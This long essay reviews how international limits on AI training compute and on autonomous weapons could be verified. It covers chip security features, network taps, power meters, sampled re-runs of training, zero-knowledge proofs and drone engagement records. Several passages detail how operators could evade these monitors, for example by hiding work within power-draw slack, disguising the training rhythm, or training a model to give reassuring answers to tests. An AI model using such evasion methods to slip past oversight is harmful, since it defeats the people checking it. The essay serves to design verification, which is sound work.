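Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely agree to limit their weapons because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. Limits would usually save rivals money, and a state can prove it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But a workable agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating without showing them so much that the inspecting state would gain by attacking the state it inspects.

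Their model shows why detection matters. Suppose a state that has promised not to arm tries to do so secretly. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it doesn't succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. The state loses S, its reward for complying, if it succeeds (because its new weapons become obvious) or if it is caught. Let G be the gain from becoming armed and k the cost of trying. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, the state has no reason to cheat if

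[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 0.5, the right side is 2.5. If the other state relies on spies and satellites and τ is 0.1, the left side is 1.9, so the state gains by cheating. If inspectors raise τ to 0.5, the left side is 5.5 and the state complies. But inspections also change what each state could expect from a war. If the inspectors learn enough to make an attack attractive, their own government may break the agreement.

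Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq's case shows that a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

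The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them ("integration"). Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so states have managed to limit them. Nuclear technology is harder to classify, but inspectors who visit a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of the economy. When a technology is both hard to classify and widely used, as with drones and cyber weapons, inspectors need a great deal of access and each visit exposes unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because states failed to agree on limits for almost every technology in it.

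A data centre that runs commercial and military work on the same chips appears to belong in the dead zone, since its racks look identical for both. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for records of how busy the chips were and what data passed between them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what else these records could reveal: how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Daley nevertheless places large clusters somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, since a building full of chips drawing many megawatts is much easier to observe than a fermenter. Inspectors may therefore be able to confirm that a cluster exists without exposing many of its owner's secrets, but checking what it is used for would expose far more.

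### Six sources of evidence

Engineers are trying to get more evidence of compliance from a site for each secret exposed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, reviews the options, drawing on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews. It considers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and assumes that a state may be determined to conceal violations. It identifies six "layers", each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own.

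| Layer | What it records | What else it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and activity inside the chip | The model and training method, if security fails | Some features on sale, but not secure against every state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or in and out of a site | Customer data and trade secrets | Detailed designs |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, heat, sound or electromagnetic emissions | Timing of jobs and sometimes the model's structure | Tests on chips and in simulation |
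| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Anything the staff know | Could begin with little preparation |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Anything the staff let slip | Could begin with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports and data from hacking | Secrets unrelated to the agreement | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call for pilot projects and for tests by teams that try to defeat the equipment.

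### Security features in and around the chip

Some recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data secret while a chip works on it. Two governments could agree on a program, each supply private data to it, and learn only the result, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. For example, one could supply a model and the other a set of test questions. A related feature, secure boot, stops a machine from starting with altered system software. With both features, a chip could keep a log of its work that its owner could not rewrite.

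Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because the evidence comes from the chip doing the work. It also requires the most trust, since China would have to believe that an American chip designer had left no backdoor, and the United States would have to believe the same of Huawei. An owner with a state's resources could also open the chip and try to extract its keys. The Scientific Advisory Board does not expect current confidential computing to withstand attacks from every state, and it found no consensus on whether hardware could verify claims between rival states. The most optimistic experts thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

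Another approach is to put a separate secure processor beside each AI chip. The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could save copies of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip communicated with. Both would sit inside an enclosure that destroyed the AI chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Each government would still have to examine the processor, but it would be simpler than the AI chip, and the two sides could design it together.

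### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Inspectors could put taps on the links between chips or on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world. Spies would want to steal the copied data, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes keeping only a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from data. Anyone with the data can recompute the code, but nobody can practically recover the data from the code or make different data that matches it.

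The taps in this design also record the time of each transmission. An auditor can later pick a transmission and ask the operator for the original data, which goes to a secure facility for checking. If the operator altered the data, the hash will not match. If the operator can show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic, the auditor has good reason to think the cluster did nothing else.

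The argument requires taps on every route in and out. An employee could get around them by carrying data on a disk, or the operator could load a secret model before the inspectors arrived. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a fuller design published by MIRI, therefore includes physical monitoring and wiping the machines' memory among its safeguards. Taps around a site also give little direct evidence about the calculations inside it. Taps between the chips would provide more evidence, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still need a way to prove from this traffic that the chips ran only the declared work. The strongest versions would also require new hardware next to the chips.

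Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic between chips instead of analysing it. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large volumes of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but allow each group only a slow connection to the rest of the site. The groups could serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables and switches but no code, so this method reveals much less than most. However, the site could no longer do large training runs that are permitted, and a rule with a low enough limit on training would also have to cover what 128 chips could do alone.

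### Power meters and other sensors

A power meter outside the chip does not depend on the owner's hardware or software, and inspectors could clamp one to a cable in an existing data centre. Two 2026 studies by the same researchers give very different impressions of how useful such a meter would be.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an operator could do undetected even if inspectors measured energy use perfectly. The energy an operation uses varies with the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and honest work could use between 1 and 1.4 joules a unit. The inspectors must accept any reading up to 140 joules. If the operator does the declared work with 100 joules, it can use the other 40 for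 hidden work, which would be enough for 80 units at half a joule each.

Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Nvidia's A100 chip can do operations on 8-bit whole numbers twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers. If declared 16-bit work fills half the available time, the chip could use the other half to do as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the full time. Using measurements on A100s and accounting for both constraints, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. This worst case combines extremes that may not occur together, but one schedule designed to deceive hid at least 41%.

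The limit fell sharply, to 5.9%, when inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed and other restrictions applied. Even that might be too much for a treaty with a low threshold. Ten thousand H100s running at their 16-bit peak could do about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 29 days. If the A100 result applied to them, 5.9% would be about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, enough for a training run that MIRI's draft treaty would ban. The same error would hardly matter if the threshold were 10^27.

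Kimpson, Baker and Graham's other study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), tested whether a meter could detect that training was happening, rather than how much computing took place. Most large training runs alternate about once a second between calculation, which draws a lot of power, and communication between chips, which draws less. The researchers used a method borrowed from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. On simulated power data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed only two meter readings a second.

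They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the uneven steps also increased the compute needed to train a model equally well by 93 to 267%.

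Combining observations would be essential, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site. The detector also responds to other work with a rhythm similar to that of training. Nobody has yet shown that it works on measurements from a real data centre.

Experiments on real chips have taken readings much closer to the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by sampling the current in a chip's power cables 10 million times a second. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2% using the chips' built-in counters, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, made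 to test whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

More detailed readings also expose more secrets. Researchers have recovered a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions. A meter that samples a building's main power supply slowly would probably reveal little beyond the size and timing of jobs. That makes it easier for a government to accept, but it leaves more uncertainty about what the chips did.

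### Staff and intelligence services

Large training projects need many people, any of whom might report a violation. Suppose each person who knows about one has a 1% chance of telling an inspector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is then 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. A state could lower that chance by telling fewer people, choosing loyal ones and punishing those who talk. The chance also falls as AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people need to know.

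Interviews have similar weaknesses. Inspectors can compare the accounts of several employees and look for contradictions, but a small group can rehearse its story. Baker and colleagues say better lie-detection technology could help, but warn that governments could abuse it. An interviewer could also ask about matters outside the agreement, so each side would probably insist on a list of permitted questions and on having its own officials in the room.

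Intelligence services need no permission, and their work already covers whatever an agreement leaves out, but other countries cannot easily check their findings. A government that publishes an intercepted message to prove a violation may lose the source once the accused state works out how the message leaked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways of checking limits on research, including whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work, search warrants and reviews of training code. It cautions that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable.

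These human sources matter most while the technical ones are immature. They are also less likely to fail for the same reason as the equipment. Network taps and analog sensors, by contrast, would probably both rely on a secure facility to analyse their data, so a rival that compromised it could defeat two of the six layers at once.

### Checking a declared training run

A method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 combines several of these tools. The developer keeps a record of its training, and inspectors repeat a small part of the work to see whether they get the same result. Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Cankaya all describe versions of it.

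The developer first divides the training run into segments and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, at the end of each. It also keeps the code, the training data in the order the model received it, and any random numbers the program used. With these records, someone else should be able to start from one checkpoint and reproduce the next.

Next, the developer commits to the records by computing a hash of each one. It can build a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until a single hash represents the whole collection. The developer gives inspectors only this final hash. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) explains how the developer can later show that a record belongs to the collection without revealing the other entries. Inspectors learn almost nothing about the model at this stage,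 but the developer can no longer change a record without changing the final hash.

The inspectors choose segments at random only after this, because otherwise the developer could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest. The chosen records go to a secure facility, where computers start from the first checkpoint, repeat the training and compare the result with the second checkpoint. Small differences do not prove cheating, because chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. The two sides must either control that order exactly or agree on how much difference to allow.

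The facility creates the greatest risk to secrets because it handles the actual weights and data. One solution is a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya's design avoids the need for one by having each side supply its own computers. If the developer's computer confirms a segment and the inspectors' computer does not, both sides know that something is wrong. The inspectors' computer could be a spying device, so Cankaya proposes disconnecting the equipment from outside networks, monitoring it physically, letting only an agreed result leave the room and wiping the equipment's memory afterwards.

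Random selection keeps the cost down. If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run k of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 5% and k = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The total number of segments hardly affects the result, provided it is much larger than k. In a run of 10,000 segments, inspectors would repeat only 0.6% of the work.

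| Share of segments that are false | Chance of choosing one in 60 re-runs | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | About 60 |
| 1% | 45% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

A small share can still be a lot of computing. A site with 100,000 H100s can do about 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so 1% of its work is 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors enforcing a ban at that level would need the larger sample. The formula also holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposed it only half the time, the chance of detection with f = 5% and k = 60 would fall from 95% to 78%.

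A matching result shows that the developer did the work described in the record, but the description may still be misleading. If the operator of a mixed site labelled the training of a targeting system as medical research, the segments would still match. Inspectors would need some way to examine the data and code inside the secure facility, but the operator would be most reluctant to show them military data. Baker and colleagues also call for tests that can detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

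### Work missing from the records

Sampling cannot detect unrecorded work. If an operator truthfully records three-quarters of its chips' activity and keeps no record of the rest, f is zero because none of the recorded segments is false. Inspectors could re-run every recorded segment without finding a problem.

They therefore need to compare the recorded work with what the site could have done, a method researchers call compute accounting. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its records cover 5.4 million, the operator has to account for the other 1.8 million, equal to 2,500 chips running all month. At the speed assumed for H100s in the previous section, those chips could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator might say that they were idle, broken or waiting for data. Power readings could then show whether the site drew as little electricity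 as it would if those chips were idle, and the taps could show whether any unexplained data went in or out.

An operator could also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If a training program can use 45% of a chip's peak speed but the operator claims that it uses only 40%, the job would take 11% less time than the records state, and the operator could use the chips for something else in that time. Inspectors could look for this by timing the segments they re-run on the same type of chip. Baker and colleagues list predicting a program's best possible speed and power use as an open research problem. A badly written program would also make an honest operator look guilty.

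A power meter alone leaves a great deal of room for hidden work. It leaves much less when inspectors also re-run declared work, because they learn how much power that work should use. The meter also covers the unrecorded hours that re-running misses. These checks apply only to sites the inspectors know about. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* leaves secret data centres out of its scope and describes the solutions to them as more political than technical.

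### Limiting what inspectors learn

Even if inspectors receive only summaries, a series of summaries can reveal more than either side intended. Daley points out that regular reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. Better AI would make such analysis more powerful, so a rival could keep the reports and learn more from them later.

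Daley proposes a standard of filterability, under which each monitoring method should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what its rivals collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he does not regard it as proof that the same could be done across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. No promise about the inspectors' equipment would stop intelligence agencies from using information they obtained elsewhere.

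Cryptographers have a more ambitious solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer might prove that a particular model produced an answer without showing anyone the model. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves that a language model calculated an answer exactly as claimed. For the three models in its evaluation, the proofs took up 106 to 477 mebibytes, and checking one took 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core.

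These figures are practical for an auditor checking a few answers, but *Sable* is not yet zero-knowledge. The auditor needs all the prompts and outputs, and using *Sable* with a secret model would in effect publish the model. Its developers plan to add this privacy. *Sable* also checks only the running of a finished model, whereas most proposed treaties limit training. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines the harder case in which an AI system's work draws on an outside source of information. Earlier mathematical work established limits on how quickly anyone can check such computations, even when they are not kept secret.

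Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. They need to measure an object to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements could reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements and gives only an agreed answer. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a test of one on uranium objects. The barrier rejected a fake made of depleted uranium and accepted genuine highly enriched uranium without revealing other information about the isotopes. The researchers built it with analog circuits, partly because nobody can fully inspect the tiny components of a modern digital chip for hidden changes. AI inspectors would have more trouble avoiding digital chips, because re-running a training segment requires the same kind of processor as the original run.

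No state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads under an arms-control agreement. A working verification device therefore doesn't show that governments would use it, but a joint test could reveal which measurements each side would refuse to allow.

### What compute checks leave unknown about capability

Even a perfect check of how much computing a developer used, and for what declared purpose, would not establish whether the resulting model was dangerous. MIRI's treaty drafters accept that better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities without a new training run when they spend more computing time on each answer. He therefore treats a limit on training as an early warning that may need replacing, not as a lasting measure of capability.

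Baker and colleagues make a related point about rules in general. Even if inspectors could confirm that a model used fewer operations than the limit, or scored below a set mark on a test of dangerous skills, someone would still have to show that the limit or mark addressed the danger that led governments to negotiate.

Testing the model directly would answer more of the question, but both sides would have secrets to protect. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a bind in which the owner does not want to hand over the weights and the testers do not want to send their questions to the owner's computers. The owner could read the questions and train the model to give reassuring answers. Confidential computing could hide the weights from the testers and the questions from the owner, though there are doubts about its security against states. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model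 they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such testing is still at an early stage.

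## Can claims about deployed military AI be checked?

Confirming that a rival still uses the software inspectors tested is especially hard when that software controls a deployed weapon. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon's sensors may be visible while the algorithm that uses them is not, so an autonomous weapon can look much like an ordinary one.

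A weapon's software can change during a flight. The US Air Force's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany crewed fighters, has switched between two companies' control programs while airborne, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. An inspector who approved one program before take-off could not be sure which one was in control later in the flight. Changing what a small drone can do takes only slightly more work. A Ukrainian firm sells a module, priced from $150, that fits onto another maker's drone and keeps it locked on a target.

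Governments have good reason to keep the code secret. An enemy who read it would learn which objects the drone recognises and how to disguise a tank so that the drone would fly past it. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem.

### Evidence that a human approves every attack

Suppose a government declares that a human approves every attack its drones make. Before deploying them, it could show a rival the operators' console, the training manuals and perhaps the code. This would establish that a person can approve attacks, but not that the drone cannot attack without approval. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots.

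During an attack, the other side can listen for radio signals between the drone and its operator. A signal shows that the two are connected, but if it is encrypted, the listener cannot tell whether the operator gave an order or only watched. Silence does not prove that the drone chose its own target, either. Some drones in Ukraine trail an optical fibre, which carries commands without any radio signal. With others, an operator chooses a target by radio and software steers the final seconds, so the drone can still hit the target without a signal if jamming cuts the link. Hindustan Times reported that the Russian and Ukrainian armies both now use this "last-mile autonomy" routinely.

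After a drone attack, investigators may have the wreckage and the attacking state may have the logs. Usually neither side has both, and each can accuse the other of fabricating its evidence.

### Human presence and human control

Even proof that a person pressed a button would not show how much that person decided. An Israeli intelligence source quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) described reviewing targets from Lavender, a system that reportedly identified 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The Israeli military disputes such accounts. According to Hindustan Times, it told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that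 Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

The wording of a rule also affects what counts as control. Gubrud and Altmann criticised the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons because it relied on an operator "selecting" the target without explaining what that involves. Selecting could mean moving a cursor over one vehicle among several, or just saying "go" when the system offers a single group. Gubrud and Altmann would require one deliberate action to choose between possible targets and another to start the attack. The commander would also need enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. This condition would probably rule out much current practice, since American commanders already use algorithms to find targets faster than people can.

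Inspectors could look in an army's records for signs that operators had real control, such as how long they took to decide, what they saw and how often they refused. These signs are hard to interpret, because an operator who approves 1,000 recommendations in a row may be careless or may have a very accurate machine. One way to tell the difference would be to insert false targets during exercises, much as airport security services test their staff with images of fake weapons. If operators approved most of the false targets too, their approvals would be weak evidence of real control.

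### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews noted after the Geneva talks. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that explodes on its target and is made by STM, a Turkish state-owned company. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used such weapons a year earlier against the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel described autonomous weapons "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints the passage.

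The panel reported how the weapons were programmed, but not whether they actually attacked without a link to an operator. Several news outlets went further and suggested that machines might have hunted down people on their own for the first time. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The same offensive involved remotely piloted aircraft, howitzers and rocket launchers, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

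Turkey denied the claim. STM's chief executive said an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), anonymous military sources said the drones flew to the target area autonomously and operators then decided whether to strike. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, who then headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, said Turkey could field the capability to attack autonomously but never attacked a target it had not fully identified.

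Outside experts also disagreed about whether the attack used machine learning. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel "heavily implies" that it did, while Jack McDonald of King's College London thought nobody could be sure. Kallenborn also noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode. Investigators would have needed the drones' settings and communication records from the days of the attack to settle the question, and neither appears to be public.

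### Two claims from Ukraine

In Libya the manufacturer denied that its drones had acted alone, but in June 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claimed that his had. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported his account of a 2024 trial. According to Small Wars Journal, which added the caution "if true", ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and two Russian soldiers died. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reported that Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. The lack of a connection made the drones autonomous, but it also removed the most obvious record of what they chose to attack. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the claim because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones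 and wants Ukraine to drop its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

The evidence is better for a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which The New York Times investigated. A small drone, flying with about five others towards a petrol station, missed and exploded near an apartment building, killing three people. Ukrainian officers and forensic specialists concluded that its software had chosen what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators also recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a consumer minicomputer that costs from $249. It was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images and the code specifying which objects to attack.

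A drone with no receiver and no fibre cannot obtain a person's approval after launch, so this is much stronger evidence than anything made public about Libya. But all of it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, the state it accuses. Nvidia examined photographs and confirmed only that the hardware was its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Accounts also differ on where investigators found the computers. Hindustan Times reported that they were in two drones from the group, while The Insider referred to the wreckage of other Russian drones. Neither outlet reported a Russian response.

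*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the drone as most people would, but its operators had sent it to a particular petrol station. Russia could accept all the physical evidence and still dispute that the drone was fully autonomous, arguing that people chose the target and the software only chose which part to hit. No treaty defines human selection precisely enough to settle that dispute. Future investigators may also have less evidence, because an army that expected an inquiry could encrypt the drone's computer or program it to erase itself.

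### An American strike in Iraq

The attacking government may not know either. On 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Soon afterward, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. The US military later accepted that the strikes had unintentionally killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

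When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used". The spokesperson then said the military had no way of knowing whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would cover software that suggests targets to people, the kind at issue here, as well as weapons that attack by themselves. If the spokesperson was right, the United States could not have shown, even internally, that this strike complied with such a promise.

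Better labelling would help. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies imagery to American forces, now attaches a standard notice to intelligence products made with AI. If the record of each strike included the notices attached to the intelligence on its target, the record would be enough to answer the question about al-Rawi.

### Sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann propose that states keep a detailed record of every attack and reveal it only if there is an inquiry. The operator's console would save the images on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander. Those codes might be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The state would keep the part of the recording leading up to the order to fire.

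A tamper-proof device at the console would then compute a hash of this recording, a digital fingerprint like the one Cankaya and colleagues would use for data-centre traffic. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know how it works. It would store the hash with the time of the order and send both to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately record the time of firing. Inspectors would collect the hashes and times on regular visits but leave the recordings with the state.

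Suppose someone later alleges that a drone attacked on its own. The state hands over its recording, and inspectors confirm that its hash matches, so the state can't have altered the recording since the attack. The console's box shows an order at 14:03:10 and the weapon's box shows a shot at 14:03:12, so the order came before the shot. If the weapon's box showed a shot at 14:03:08, or held no matching hash, the state would have to explain why.

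The recording would not prove that a person made the decision, because a state could let software choose the target and tell a soldier to press the button on cue. The system also covers only registered weapons. It would expose little before an inquiry, but the time stamps in a stolen database would reveal how many attacks a force had made and when. That is more than Gubrud and Altmann suggest when they say that such a database would contain only gibberish.

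The design works better for aircraft that return to base than for the drones now common in Ukraine. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own glass box, and jamming may stop the console's hash from reaching it. The console's record would survive and could show which target the operator approved, but not whether the drone hit it. Gubrud and Altmann called their design a conceptual sketch, and no state appears to have adopted it.

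Honest states might gain the most from such records. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. A false accusation of an autonomous attack could therefore end a promise both sides had kept, unless the accused state could produce records its enemy believed.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that engagement records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together be enough to verify a ban, because any programme large enough to threaten a state's security would be hard to hide. This is plausible for swarms meant to destroy warships or air defences, which would need extensive trials, but less so for a small drone with a $249 computer. Trials of last-mile autonomy, which a treaty might permit, would also look much like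 trials of a forbidden system.

### Observed tests and weapon reviews

A state could also invite its rivals to watch tests. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry held trials in which each drone had to lock on to a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Those trials measured how well a drone attacks, but a test for arms control would have to show that the drone does not attack without human approval.

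If inspectors showed a drone 300 targets without approving an attack and it attacked none, they could be 95% confident that it would attack without approval less than 1% of the time (0.99^300 is about 5%). That conclusion would apply only to the same software in similar conditions. The software might also detect the test and behave differently. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when they detected an emissions test, which American regulators exposed in 2015. Realistic tests would also show observers what the drone fails to recognise, which an enemy would want to know. No state appears to have let a rival test an autonomous weapon in this way.

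Lamberth and Scharre describe two ways to keep the tested version of a weapon's software in place. A device on the weapon could alert inspectors to any software change, but then an ordinary update on the eve of a conflict might look like preparation to break the treaty. The manufacturer could instead store the approved code in memory that nobody can rewrite, but the owner would then struggle to fix faults or respond to new enemy tactics. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until states can solve the problem of updates.

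Disclosing how a state reviews new weapons would be easier. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, but not to publish the findings. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it conducts legal reviews under its own policy and publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. States have already tried disclosing procedures, and doing so reveals few secrets. But this disclosure proves only what officials are supposed to check, and the procedures can change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year.

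### Limits that inspectors can count

Lamberth and Scharre suggest avoiding the software problem by limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remotely operated ones. Several Cold War treaties took this approach, limiting whole classes of missile because a limit on only those with nuclear warheads would have been harder to verify. Under such limits, inspectors would learn how many weapons a state had and where it kept them, but would not need to see any code.

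The table extends Lamberth and Scharre's analysis to five possible limits, starting with the easiest to check.

| Limit | How a rival could check it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large uncrewed aircraft | Satellites and visits to air bases | Their software, and all small drones |
| Ban on all small armed drones | Any such drone is evidence of a violation | Civilian drones that an army arms later |
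| Rules for uncrewed vessels near other ships | Crews of the other ships can watch | Different software for wartime |
| Limit on compute for training | Chip counts and data-centre inspections | Small models that run on cheap computers |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing is visible from outside | Most violations |

Under existing controls, a numerical limit can easily miss the weapon that causes concern. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement among 35 governments, is strictest about systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was 14 kilometres from the front line. A range limit low enough to cover the drone involved would cover almost every armed drone in the war.

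Numerical caps have a similar weakness. The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed jets by the end of the decade, at about $30 million each. A treaty could cap these jets, and satellites and inspectors could probably count them. But for the price of one jet, an army could buy 200,000 of the $150 modules that help small drones stay locked on a target.

A legislature could assess a cap on such jets much as it has assessed caps on missiles. The US Secretary of State could explain to senators how American satellites would count the aircraft and how large an error to expect. If the agreement instead promised that humans would approve every attack, the Secretary would have to explain how inspectors could detect a software change made after they left. Engagement records would help only after an attack, so if a state switched its whole fleet to autonomous attack on the first night of a war, they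 would arrive too late to meet Nitze's standard. Senators would probably find the cap easier to approve.

Approving the cap might achieve little if the danger comes from software or cheap drones. A ban on all small armed drones would cover more of the danger but would also take away remotely operated drones that armies now depend on. Lamberth and Scharre find that states resist limits on weapons of high military value. They suggest starting with rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement. A captain can see whether an uncrewed ship keeps its distance, but not whether a human approved its course, so such rules would leave the promise in the US-China understanding unverified.

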